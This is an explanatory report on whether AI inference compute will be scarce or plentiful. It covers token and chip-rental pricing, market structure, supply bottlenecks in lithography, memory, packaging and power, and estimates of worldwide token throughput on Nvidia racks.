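# Will AI inference compute be scarce or plentiful? Forecasts of demand, supply, prices and access

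## Inference compute and how it is bought and sold

Inference is running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce answers or actions, for tasks ranging from a one-line question to hours of work on a codebase. It requires compute, which is the processing capacity of AI chips and the memory, networking and electricity they need. Demand can jump within months, but new capacity takes years to build, and forecasters disagree about whether inference compute will be scarce or plentiful. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that demand is growing faster than the capacity to serve it. The technology analyst Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, agrees that there is a supply crunch but calls it unstable, with a trillion dollars or more of data-centre spending on the way. Epoch AI also thinks it plausible that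 the market will split, with capacity for the best models scarce and expensive while smaller models stay cheap.

### What a running model uses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. When a request arrives, the chips first process the whole input in parallel and keep the intermediate results in memory. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips must fetch the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from memory, along with the stored results for all the text so far. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Its trillion weights fill about 500 gigabytes in the compact format that Epoch AI assumes. Moving that much data to produce one token for one user would be too expensive, so operators process requests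 in batches, with a single pass over the weights producing the next token for hundreds of users.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the arithmetic for the simplest case, a single chip and short texts:

GPU-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) / (b × B) and (2 × N) / C

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI work. N is the number of weights, p the bytes each weight occupies, B the bytes per second the memory can deliver, C the operations per second the chip can perform, and b the number of users in the batch. The left-hand term is the time spent fetching weights, which the whole batch shares. The right-hand term is the time spent on calculation, which takes two operations per weight for every token and can't be shared. Larger batches make tokens cheaper until the two terms are equal, after which they only make users wait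 longer.

The formula leaves out the stored results, which matter little unless the text is long. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce one-fortieth as many output tokens per second when each request has 128,000 input tokens instead of 8,000.

This is why agents are so expensive to run. An agent is a model working in a loop. It reads a file, runs a command, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Each call to the model includes the conversation so far, as *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, so the model receives the same text repeatedly. If an agent makes 50 calls and adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation each time, the model receives 1,275,000 tokens in total, although the final conversation is only 50,000 tokens long.

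Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured an even larger gap in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They ran eight leading models on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code with several exchanges, and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost. Token use was hard to predict, differing by up to thirtyfold between runs at the same problem.

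Those multiples overstate the difference in chip time, because operators can keep the results for repeated text and skip most of the recalculation. Galaxy, an investment firm with stakes in two companies that deal in chip-time prices, reports in *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* that coding agents reuse 85–97% of each prompt in this way and that 90% reuse cuts the chip bill roughly tenfold. Even after that saving, an agent's task would need roughly a hundred times the compute of a chat.

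### Two prices that can move apart

Forecasters often speak of "the price of compute" when there are two. Chip time sells in dollars per GPU-hour, mostly to companies. Model output sells in dollars per million tokens, to anyone. A company that rents chips and sells tokens lives on the difference, which Galaxy writes as:

margin per GPU-hour = token price × tokens per hour × utilisation − hourly rent

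Utilisation is the share of time a chip spends on paid work. Suppose a seller pays $2.74 an hour to rent an Nvidia H100 chip, the price on one index in July 2026, and the chip serves 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour. At $0.90 per million tokens, a fully busy chip earns $3.24 an hour, which leaves 50 cents after rent. The seller breaks even at about 85% utilisation. At 50%, revenue falls to $1.62 and the seller loses $1.12 an hour.

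The same equation also gives the lowest token price that covers the rent, which is 76 cents per million tokens if the chip is always busy and $1.52 if it is busy half the time. At $3.28 an hour, which the index reached in May, even a fully used chip would need 91 cents. But if better software doubled the chip's output, 38 cents would cover the July rent. Rents can therefore rise while token prices fall, and both have happened. Galaxy compares a 17% rise in the H100 index between January 2025 and July 2026 with a roughly eightfold fall in the price of output from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The eightfold figure overstates the fall, because it compares the older R1 model with V4 Flash when DeepSeek also sells the more expensive V4 Pro, but the price clearly fell.

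Faster answers also cost more per token. To speed them up, operators process fewer requests at once, so each chip-hour yields fewer tokens. Galaxy gives the example of a model that, on the same type of hardware, costs $0.56 per million tokens at 50 tokens a second and $4 at 125 tokens a second.

Token prices also vary by type of token and by model. Sellers usually charge less for input than for output, and least for input they have already processed and stored, according to Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that prices halve every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years among mid-range models, with almost no steady trend among flagship models. This is partly because Du defines a flagship as any model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so models that get cheap enough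 drop out of the group. The prices buyers actually pay are a better guide. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price per token stayed roughly constant during 2025 because customers kept moving to better models, even as the price of any given level of ability fell sharply.

Nobody can store or resell any of these tokens, as Du points out. An unused chip-hour is lost, so there is no stockpile of tokens to ease a shortage.

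### Who sells to whom

The supply chain for inference compute begins with chipmakers, mainly Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own chips. The chipmakers' largest customers are hyperscalers, large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which use some chips themselves and rent out others. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius rent out AI chips and do little else. The companies that rent these chips include frontier labs, which train the most capable models, and inference providers such as Together AI and Fireworks, which mostly run open-weight models that others have trained. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter charge a fee to send software developers' requests to whichever provider suits them. The end users are individuals, software firms, and companies that build AI into their own work.

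Many firms play several roles in this market at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use; they rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google owns an enormous fleet, rents part of it to outsiders including Anthropic, sells access to its own Gemini models, and rents capacity from SpaceX, the rocket company that now also runs AI data centres. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to use. The number of chips in the world is also a poor guide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped labs probably accounted for under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training.

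Customers can rent chips for anything from an hour to several years. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps to arrange rentals, divides the market by length of commitment. AI labs dominate the long end, signing for four or five years and tens of thousands of chips at a time. These long-term contracts are usually "take-or-pay", so the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. They exist in large part because neoclouds borrow most of the cost of their hardware. Lenders want to see a long contract or a guarantee from a hyperscaler with a strong credit rating before they lend, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026).

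Smaller labs and AI companies rent chips on leases of three months to three years, and large ones use these leases for overflow. Spot renters pay an hourly price for immediate access to a chip, with no long commitment. Shorter commitments can cost more, so a reported GPU price means little without the length of the lease. In July 2026, Nishball and colleagues used $6.75 an hour for a one-year lease of Nvidia's GB300 chip and about $4.00 an hour for a fixed six-year contract.

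Users of finished models rarely see any of this. Developers typically pay a flat price per token, and can often get half off if they wait up to a day for the answer. Individuals buy subscriptions with a usage quota. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's plans ran from $20 to $200 a month. *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) notes that the tiers offered the same family of models and differed in how much compute the customer could use.

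### How to recognise a shortage

In a buyer's market, sellers compete to fill idle capacity, so prices fall towards running cost and buyers set the terms. In a seller's market, capacity is short, and buyers competing for it push prices above cost and have to accept the sellers' terms.

| Sign | Buyer's market | Seller's market |
|---|---|---|
| Price against cost | Close to the cost of running the chips | Well above it |
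| Waiting time | Chips available at once | Months, or no offer at all |
| Contracts | Short, with little money up front | Long, with large prepayments |
| Quotas | Generous or absent | Tight, especially at busy hours |
| Idle capacity | Plenty, and sellers discount to fill it | Almost none |

Chip rental shifted from a buyer's market to a seller's market around the end of 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, neoclouds previously had spare chips and undercut each other to keep them busy, but by early 2026 they could choose their customers and start dates and ask for larger upfront payments.

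A high price alone is weak evidence that compute is scarce, because a lab with a model that nobody can match will charge more than the model costs to run, even when chips are idle. When DeepSeek released a reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1, Du took the gap as proof that the earlier premium reflected market power and not cost. Cost also depends on which expenses are counted. The gross margins of 40–50% that Evans cites for inference are calculated after the cost of servers but before the cost of training the next model.

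Conditions in the two markets can also differ at the same time. In July 2026 Nishball and colleagues still saw a seller's market in short-term chip leases, with some neoclouds demanding payment for the whole contract upfront. That summer Galaxy counted more than a dozen companies offering the same DeepSeek model, at prices that differed fourfold.

A steady price can be just as misleading. Suppose a provider has 100 chips and customers want 130 at the posted rate. It can raise the rate until demand falls to 100, or keep the rate and turn away requests for 30, in which case the published price doesn't reflect the shortage. Many sellers keep their rates steady. Providers of on-demand chips tend to change their prices only occasionally, which is why SemiAnalysis regards utilisation as the better signal in that part of the market. Prices of closed models, which only the developer and its partners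 can run, change even less often. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open ones.

In the winter of 2025–26, for example, the price history on SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page shows the composite H100 price between $2.80 and $2.84 in every month from October to March. Yet it marks some rental terms as sold out from February, and one-year contract prices had already begun to rise by then. For subscribers, the quota changes rather than the fee. A subscriber who pays the same $20 for three-quarters of the former allowance, and uses all of it, pays a third more per token.

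### How buyers respond to price

How far prices must move to close a gap between supply and demand depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity demanded when the price changes by 1%. It is negative because people buy less when prices rise, but economists often quote only its size. Cutting use by a tenth takes a price rise of about 23% if the elasticity is 0.5, and nearly 70% if it is 0.2.

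How efficiency affects demand for chips also depends on elasticity. Suppose new software halves the chip time each token needs, and the price of tokens halves with it. People will use more tokens, an increase economists call the rebound effect. If elasticity is 0.5, they use about 1.4 times as many, and total chip time falls by about 30%. If it is 1.5, they use 2.8 times as many, and total chip time rises by about 40%. When elasticity is above one, the rebound outweighs the saving, a result known as the Jevons paradox.

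A forecast of scarcity or plenty has to consider these quantities in the order they affect each other. The stock of working chips and the efficiency of the software running on them determine how many tokens the world can produce. How many tokens people and companies demand depends on what they find worth doing at current prices. Any gap between supply and demand changes prices by an amount that depends on elasticity, and prices, contracts and quotas together determine who gets access to which models. High rents also lead investors to order more chips, but these add to supply only after the factories and power connections are ready.

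## How many AI chips will be built and powered

A chip factory, or fab, makes AI processors from silicon wafers, using lithography machines that print circuit patterns with light. A packaging plant joins each processor to stacks of memory, and the finished chips go into servers in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling. Analysts forecast supply by estimating how much compute each stage could support in a given year and taking the lowest estimate as the limit.

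Forecasters often count AI chips in gigawatts, the power the servers draw. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, puts new capacity in the United States at roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026. He estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's new Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers made with the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 made with the older 5-nanometre process, and 170,000 memory wafers.

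The main bottleneck in AI chip production keeps changing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), it was packaging in late 2024 and memory in 2025. Epoch AI expects leading-edge wafers to become a more serious constraint next. Its *Methodology* page gives the capacity estimates behind that history.

| Stage | Capacity | Time needed to add more | When it limits supply |
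|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | About 70 a year | Just over 100 a year by 2030 | From 2028 or 2029 (Patel) |
| Leading-edge wafers | About 1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025 | Two to three years for a fab | Increasingly, over the next few years (Epoch AI) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Sold out at all three suppliers | Two years for a fab | 2025 to 2027 (Epoch AI) |
| Packaging | 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 | Less than for a fab | Late 2024 to early 2025 (Epoch AI) |
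| Power | About 60 gigawatts of large gas turbines a year, for all customers | Two to three years for large turbines, less for other generators | Around 2025, easing later (Patel) |
| Buildings | About 20 gigawatts of new US server capacity in 2026 | Eight months to a year | Delays at individual sites (Patel) |

### Lithography machines and wafers

The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. A 3-nanometre wafer passes through one about 20 times. Patel adds up the passes for all the wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin chips, memory included, and gets about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so:

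machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 / (75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9) ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to three and a half EUV machines for each gigawatt of capacity added per year. The world has 250 to 300 of these machines and, on Patel's forecast of ASML's output, will have about 700 by 2030. If all 700 made AI chips, they could support 200 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

Three and a half ASML machines cost about $1.2 billion, and the gigawatt of data centre that depends on them costs about $50 billion. Patel argues that ASML can't double its output, even with that much money at stake, because its suppliers can't double theirs. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in small numbers, with perhaps fewer than a thousand specialists, and ASML's network includes more than 10,000 suppliers. Many of these suppliers have been through booms and busts. Each company in the chain orders a little less than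 its customers ask for, so the orders that reach the bottom of the chain are smaller than the demand at the top.

The 200-gigawatt ceiling is still seven to ten times current additions, which Patel puts at 20 to 30 gigawatts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of the ceiling. The ceiling is too low for every large lab and cloud company to add that much at once while phones and computers also get the chips they need.

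A nearer limit is space for the machines. Patel names clean rooms, the dust-free halls inside fabs, as the main bottleneck for 2026 and 2027. JPMorgan's analysts expect equipment to become the tightest constraint in 2027, according to 龙's article *摩根大通：“开源冲击”、“AI安全”都不是问题* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Their date for equipment is earlier than Patel's because the bank counts all the tools a fab needs. It expects memory makers to start filling new clean rooms in 2027 and 2028, just as the chip manufacturer TSMC, its rivals Intel and Samsung, and the owners of older fabs also buy more equipment.

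### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory packaged beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and by May 2026 all three had effectively sold out. Epoch AI cites reports that customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines. The four largest US designers of AI chips spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

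Ordinary memory is a poor substitute for HBM. Patel calculates that one stack of the latest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory taking up the same length of chip edge delivers at most 128 gigabytes a second. A processor with ordinary memory would spend most of its time waiting for the model's weights. But a wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte for AI displaces three or four gigabytes that could have gone to phones and PCs. Patel's firm projected that phone sales would fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, with sales of cheaper phones falling most.

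Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. They resumed only after prices had soared, which is why Patel expects little new fab space before late 2027 or 2028. In February 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, also predicted "No relief until 2028." Nine months later, JPMorgan saw no meaningful additions to capacity before early 2028 and estimated that cloud companies held only two to three weeks' stock of AI chips, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Finds No Broad Peak Signal Across Semiconductor Cycle*.

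Supply can grow much faster when the technology is simpler, as it is in packaging. TSMC joins processors and memory with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). CoWoS capacity grew roughly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The BOCOM International report *科技行业：2027年AI增长能见度上升* (王, 2026) forecasts 220,000 by the end of 2027. The substrates beneath the packages are harder to expand. JPMorgan puts the lead time for new substrate plants at about two and a half years and expects the substrate shortage to grow.

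### Power and buildings

Patel thinks the world can find enough electricity if data centres are willing to pay more for it. Only three companies make the large, efficient gas turbines that power stations prefer, and buyers are already paying deposits for delivery in 2028 and 2029. But data centres can run on converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment that have data-centre orders for hundreds of gigawatts. It expects about half of the data-centre capacity added late in the decade to run on power generated on site.

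Doing this costs little compared with the chips. Patel puts the full cost of an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years. If the price of electricity doubled, that would rise to about $1.50. Some AI labs were already signing contracts for H100s at $2.40 an hour.

The US grid could also supply data centres. Operators build it for the hottest days of the year, so much of its roughly one terawatt of capacity usually sits idle. Patel estimates that batteries and rarely used backup plants could cover those peaks and free about 200 gigawatts for data centres, though regulators would have to allow it. Each gigawatt of servers needs 1.2–1.3 gigawatts of supply, because cooling and transmission use some of the power.

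This argument is stronger on cost than on timing. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the company might have chips it could not plug in because the buildings were not finished. Patel also describes construction delays at Microsoft, Amazon, Google and several smaller clouds. Labour could become scarcer too. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has only about 800,000 electricians. Patel's solution is to build whole rows of servers in factories, mostly in Asia, so that workers on site have fewer cables and pipes to connect.

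### Three growth rates

Chip sales show how much compute has actually come through this chain. Epoch AI counts it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak calculation speed. Three growth rates from its data are in circulation:

| Growth per year | What grew | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Compute in the chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 |
| 2.6 times | Compute in all chips sold to date | Year to mid-2026 |
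| 3.3 times | Compute in the chips sold each quarter | Since 2022 |

The first two come from the research summaries on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. The third is a trend fitted to quarterly sales, as Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, although Epoch AI describes it as growth in "total available computing capacity". It is higher than 2.5 because it includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and the H100. Epoch AI finds weak signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they may only reflect the wait for Rubin, which had not yet appeared in Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter ending in July 2026.

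The world's total AI compute and quarterly chip sales now grow at similar rates because most of that compute is new. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so companies must have bought about 13 million that year. If sales grow 2.5 times in 2026, they will reach about 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 total. Another year of the same sales growth would add about 83 million and bring the total to about 137 million.

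Epoch AI estimates that chips take one or two quarters to go from sale to operation, so probably only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI bases this unit on calculation speed and warns that chips with the same rating can differ in memory, which matters more for inference than for training. On a measure designed for running agents, capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026.

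### What remains when AI has taken the wafers

Growth of about three times a year is roughly the product of three factors:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (wafers taken from other products) ≈ 3.0

The first is close to Epoch AI's finding that AI chips give about 30% more performance per dollar each year. The second fits Patel's counts of EUV machines. Adding 70 to a stock of 250 to 300 increases it by about 25%, while adding 100 to a stock of 600 in 2030 would increase it by only 17%.

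Wafer output has recently grown by more than a factor of 1.2 a year. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.5 million wafers at 3 and 5 nanometres in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, a rise of about half. By the last quarter of 2025, output was only 30% higher than a year earlier. Epoch AI infers these numbers from TSMC's revenue by assuming fixed prices, so a price rise would look like extra wafers. A factor of 1.2 may be too low for 2025, but it is a reasonable guess for years when machines limit output.

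The third factor, growth in AI's share of wafers, can't continue indefinitely because that share can't exceed 100%. How soon it reaches the limit depends on which wafers are counted. Apple took most of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia alone to have about 70% of it by 2027. If AI's share of that output rose from 60% to 86% in a year, the third factor would be 1.43 instead of 1.8, and total growth would be 2.4 times. Taking all the remaining wafers after that would add only 16%.

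AI chip designers would take longer to use up all 3- to 5-nanometre production. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest used only about 12% of it in 2025. If that share grew 1.8 times a year, it would reach 100% around 2029. In practice it will stop growing sooner, because phones, PCs and networking equipment will still use some of the wafers, and a chip designed for one process can't simply be moved to another.

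Once this factor is gone, sales of compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year (1.4 × 1.2), doubling every 16 months instead of every eight. Over three years they would grow about fivefold instead of 27-fold.

Growth in the compute available to users would slow more gradually than sales growth. If total compute has been tripling each year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. If sales growth then dropped suddenly to 1.7 times a year, the total would still grow about 2.1 times in the first year and 1.9 times in the second. Whether users felt a shortage would depend on how fast demand was growing.

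### Forecasts of chips and gigawatts

Banks usually forecast the number of chips. In October 2026 JPMorgan forecast shipments of 26.4 million AI chips in 2027, as the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported in *摩根大通：2027年定制AI芯片出货量占比或超越GPU*. The total includes 9.5 million TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

王's forecast for BOCOM International is higher, at 34.5 million chips in 2027 and 52.3 million in 2028, a rise of about 52%. For the compute sold to grow 2.5 times in 2028, the average chip would also have to become about 1.65 times as powerful. That is more than the 1.4 times in the calculation above, so either chips must improve faster or compute will grow more slowly.

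BOCOM's 2027 figure includes 5 million Chinese chips, which may partly explain why it differs from JPMorgan's. Counts like these also mix very different chips. In Epoch AI's data, a TPU v5e from 2023 counts as about a fifth of an H100, while the average TPU shipped in the third quarter of 2026 counts as two and a half H100s.

Nvidia's guidance to investors suggests that it could have sold roughly a sixth more than it expected to deliver in the financial year that roughly matches 2027. 王 reports that Nvidia's managers expected revenue to grow more than 70% that year, given the limits on supply, and said that demand would at least double without those limits. As a seller, though, Nvidia has an interest in describing its products as scarce.

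Supply can also jump. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs with the compute of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. Doubling every quarter would multiply shipments by 16 in a year, which no forecast of wafer or memory supply could support. Broadcom began production shipments of a new model, the TPU 8i, around the same time, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, so part of the jump probably came from that launch.

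Broadcom expects to supply Anthropic with 5 gigawatts of chips in 2027 and another 10 gigawatts in 2028, according to Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*. If those chips needed as much lithography per gigawatt as Rubin, the 2028 order alone would occupy 35 EUV machines for a year, half as many as ASML now makes in a year.

Some of these plans are firmer than others. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* records a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027, part of an agreement to deploy 10 gigawatts by 2029. Broadcom expected to deploy 3 gigawatts for Meta by the end of 2028 but had received an order for only 1 gigawatt.

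### How supply could grow faster

Chip suppliers and data centres have overcome bottlenecks before. The packaging shortage eased within about a year as TSMC expanded, and data centres that could not get a grid connection began to generate their own power. High prices may similarly ease shortages of memory and wafers, although fabs take a long time to build.

Installing chips faster can raise working compute quickly, but only once. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave needed about three months to bring delivered hardware into service in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, removing a three-month delay across the industry would raise working compute by about a quarter. This requires finished buildings with power.

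Custom chips such as Google's TPUs ease the supply limits less than their growth suggests, because they need the same wafers, memory and packaging as Nvidia's chips. JPMorgan expects custom chips to rise from 32% of AI chips shipped in 2025 to 56% in 2027. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more TPU capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Custom chips do give buyers an alternative to Nvidia, and a better design can get more work out of each wafer.

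Older chips are also staying in use. Labs were signing new two- and three-year contracts for H100s that had already run for two years. Patel estimates that if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, the hourly value of an H100 would fall to about $0.70 once Rubin was plentiful. Keeping old chips running helps their owners more than it helps total supply. At 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than five years old make up only about 1% of all the compute ever sold. If growth slowed to 1.7-fold, they would make up about 7%, and keeping them running would matter more.

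The existing fabs may also produce more than Patel's machine count implies. That count leaves out improvements in ASML's machines, whose speed and accuracy have risen quickly. Memory makers also plan to stack memory cells vertically around the end of the decade. This would yield many more bits per EUV pass, but the makers would first have to refit their fabs.

Manufacturers could also build new AI chips in older 7-nanometre fabs, which can work without EUV machines. Each chip would be less powerful, so a model would have to be spread over more of them, and moving data between chips is far slower than moving it within one. Patel thinks this is unlikely but possible if compute becomes valuable enough to justify the extra chips and electricity.

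## How many tokens those chips can serve

The number of tokens a chip can produce depends on the model it runs, the length of the text and the speed users expect. Epoch AI fixed all three when it estimated the world's inference capacity in May 2026. It assumed that every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 was running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and that every user needed at least 35 tokens a second. These 3.4 million chips provided roughly 40% of the world's AI compute.

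Nvidia connects the chips in racks of 72. A GB200 rack can perform 720,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. It has 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory and can move 576 terabytes a second between that memory and the processors. A GB300 rack has the same bandwidth but calculates one and a half times as fast and has 20.7 terabytes of memory. Epoch AI estimates sales of about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks.

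### Prefill and decode

Prefill is the processing of the input, and decode is the writing of the answer. Along the way, the chips compute and store two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which together make up the KV cache.

As in Erdil's formula, each stage takes as long as the slower of its two tasks, moving data and calculating. The tasks can overlap because a chip can fetch the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer.

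Take a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, running on one GB200 rack. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token. At two operations per weight, prefill needs:

8,000 tokens × 32 billion weights × 2 = 512 trillion operations

The rack can do that in 0.7 milliseconds. Calculating attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request. Moving the data takes far less time per request when the batch is large, because the rack reads the weights once for the whole batch. Reading those 500 gigabytes at 576 terabytes a second takes 0.87 milliseconds, and writing each user's KV cache, about 280 megabytes, adds 0.0005 milliseconds.

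In decode, moving data takes longer than calculating. The rack has to read the weights again for every output token, so 1,000 tokens take 868 milliseconds whether it is serving one user or hundreds. It also has to read each user's KV cache 1,000 times, which adds about half a millisecond per user. Adding the two stages gives these times for a batch of B users:

| Stage | Calculating (milliseconds) | Moving data (milliseconds) |
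|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens in | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens out | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |
| Both | 1.5 × B | 869 + 0.5 × B |

If the rack finished prefill before starting decode, its memory links would be mostly idle during prefill and its processors mostly idle during decode. Operators avoid this with chunked prefill, in which the rack uses its spare processing power to work through the next batch's input in pieces while it generates answers for the current batch. The time for a batch is then the larger of the two totals in the bottom row. These are equal when 1.5 × B = 869 + 0.5 × B, which gives a batch of 869 users.

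Adding users makes tokens cheaper until the batch reaches 869 users. A batch of 100 takes 919 milliseconds and yields 100,000 tokens, or about 109,000 a second. A batch of 869 takes 1.3 seconds and yields about 667,000 a second. The processors are then fully busy, so a batch of 2,000 still yields 667,000 a second, and each user's speed falls from 767 tokens a second to 333. Epoch AI's more detailed version of the calculation gives a maximum of 610,000 to 640,000 tokens a second.

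That version includes speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a pass through the large model. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding throughput at a given batch size and raises total throughput by 1.6 to 2 times. It helps only while moving data is the limit, so it doesn't raise throughput on a rack that already has enough users to keep its processors busy.

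Real hardware shows the same trade-off between total output and speed per user. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a test of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system produced 804 tokens a second with five requests running at once, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced about 48,900 a second in total but only 32 per user, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

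### From theory to working racks

Racks do not reach the speeds on their specification sheets, so Epoch AI adjusted its formula to fit 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips. K2.5 appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, a public set of benchmarks run by SemiAnalysis. The predicted waiting times were closest to the measured ones when Epoch AI set calculation to 65% of the chips' rated speed, data movement to 30% of its rated speed, and a fixed delay to 5 milliseconds per token.

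The result is about 400,000 tokens a second for each GB200 rack. Most of the drop from 640,000 comes from the first correction, which cuts the figure to 65%, or 416,000. The low figure for moving data, which also covers traffic between chips, mainly raises the number of users a rack needs. Without speculative decoding, the batch size at which calculation becomes the limit rises from 869 to about 4,500, even before counting the fixed delay. A provider with too few customers to fill batches of that size gets fewer tokens from the same rack.

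This correction is the weakest step in the estimate. Without it, the formula overestimated the measured speeds fivefold on average, though the error was smaller in the runs with the highest throughput, which are the most relevant. Even the largest Kimi systems in the data were much smaller than a full 72-chip rack, so the figure of 400,000 is an extrapolation.

Multiplying it by 27,000 racks gives 10.8 billion tokens a second, and the GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for two longer inputs, always with 1,000 tokens of output:

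| Input tokens | Typical use | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Per person on Earth, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General questions | 20 billion | 7 million |
| 25,000 | An average coding-agent request | 6 billion | 2 million |
| 128,000 | A long coding session | 500 million | 150,000 |

### Why long inputs cost so much

Increasing the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, a factor of 16, cuts output by a factor of 40. The work done with the weights grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so it increases 16 times. The work done in attention increases 256 times, because there are 16 times as many tokens and each has up to 16 times as much text to refer back to. The fortyfold fall in output lies between these two increases.

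Long inputs also fill memory. At 128,000 tokens, one user's KV cache is about 4.5 gigabytes, and the rack must read all of it for every new token. Kimi stores keys and values in compressed form, so it needs far less memory per user than a model of similar shape without this compression. The compression requires about four times as many attention calculations during decode.

The figure of 500 million is probably too low for agents, however, because Epoch AI treated every request as new, ignoring results stored from an agent's earlier steps. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In runs with a DeepSeek model, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens, and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000 input tokens. More than 95% of the input was text the system had already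 processed.

If a rack reuses 95% of a long input, it does a twentieth of the work with the weights and about a tenth of the attention work. The saving on attention is smaller because the new tokens come at the end, and each must be compared with all the text before it. But the rack still has to read the whole cache to write each new token. Epoch AI's figures imply a rough upper limit on output. At 30% of its rated bandwidth, a rack moves about 173 terabytes a second, enough to read a 4.5-gigabyte cache 38,000 times. Across 48,000 racks, that makes 1.8 billion tokens a second, or perhaps 5 billion if speculative decoding tripled it. Even if prefill took no time, the racks would produce at most a quarter as many tokens per second in long agent sessions as they do for short requests.

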